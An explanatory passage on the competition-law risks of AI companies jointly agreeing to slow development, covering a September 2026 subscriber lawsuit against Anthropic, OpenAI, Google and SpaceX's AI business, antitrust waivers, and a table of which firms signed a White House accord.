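Competition law limits what the companies can agree to. When rivals agree to release fewer products or release them later, customers are usually worse off, and courts treat many such agreements as illegal cartels. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

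A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, takes much less legal risk than a group that promises to slow down together, but acting alone is also much less effective. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Gan points out that Justice Department guidance already allows officials to weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and technical standards instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Testing standards could fairly easily qualify for this treatment. A limit on research speed is harder to defend because it delays better products, which is what the subscribers are complaining about.

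A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. It would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

Three companies can agree and check on one another more easily than ten, because they form only three pairs of rivals that have to trust each other, compared with 45 pairs among ten companies. But three companies can also fix prices more easily, so regulators have more reason to be suspicious of them.

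### Which corporations have joined

Support for slowing down is strongest among developers at or near the frontier. The table shows which companies' leaders Fudenberg and Koh name as supporters in September, and which companies signed the accord or are defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit.

| Company | Signed the White House accord | Leader named as supporting a slower pace | Sued by subscribers |
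|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, Amodei | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, Altman | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes, Hassabis | Yes |
| SpaceX | Yes, as xAI | Yes, Musk | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, and drafted it | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | No |
| Amazon | No | No | No |

Fudenberg and Koh's list is not complete, so executives at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon may have supported the idea too. But the pattern makes sense, because if every company slowed down, the leaders would stay ahead and the others would stay behind. Meta could support the accord without giving up much, because audits don't stop it from gaining on the leaders.

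Microsoft and Amazon will have less influence on the race until they get near the frontier. But they could catch up if the leaders slowed down and they did not, so an agreement that excludes them would become harder to keep as their models improve.
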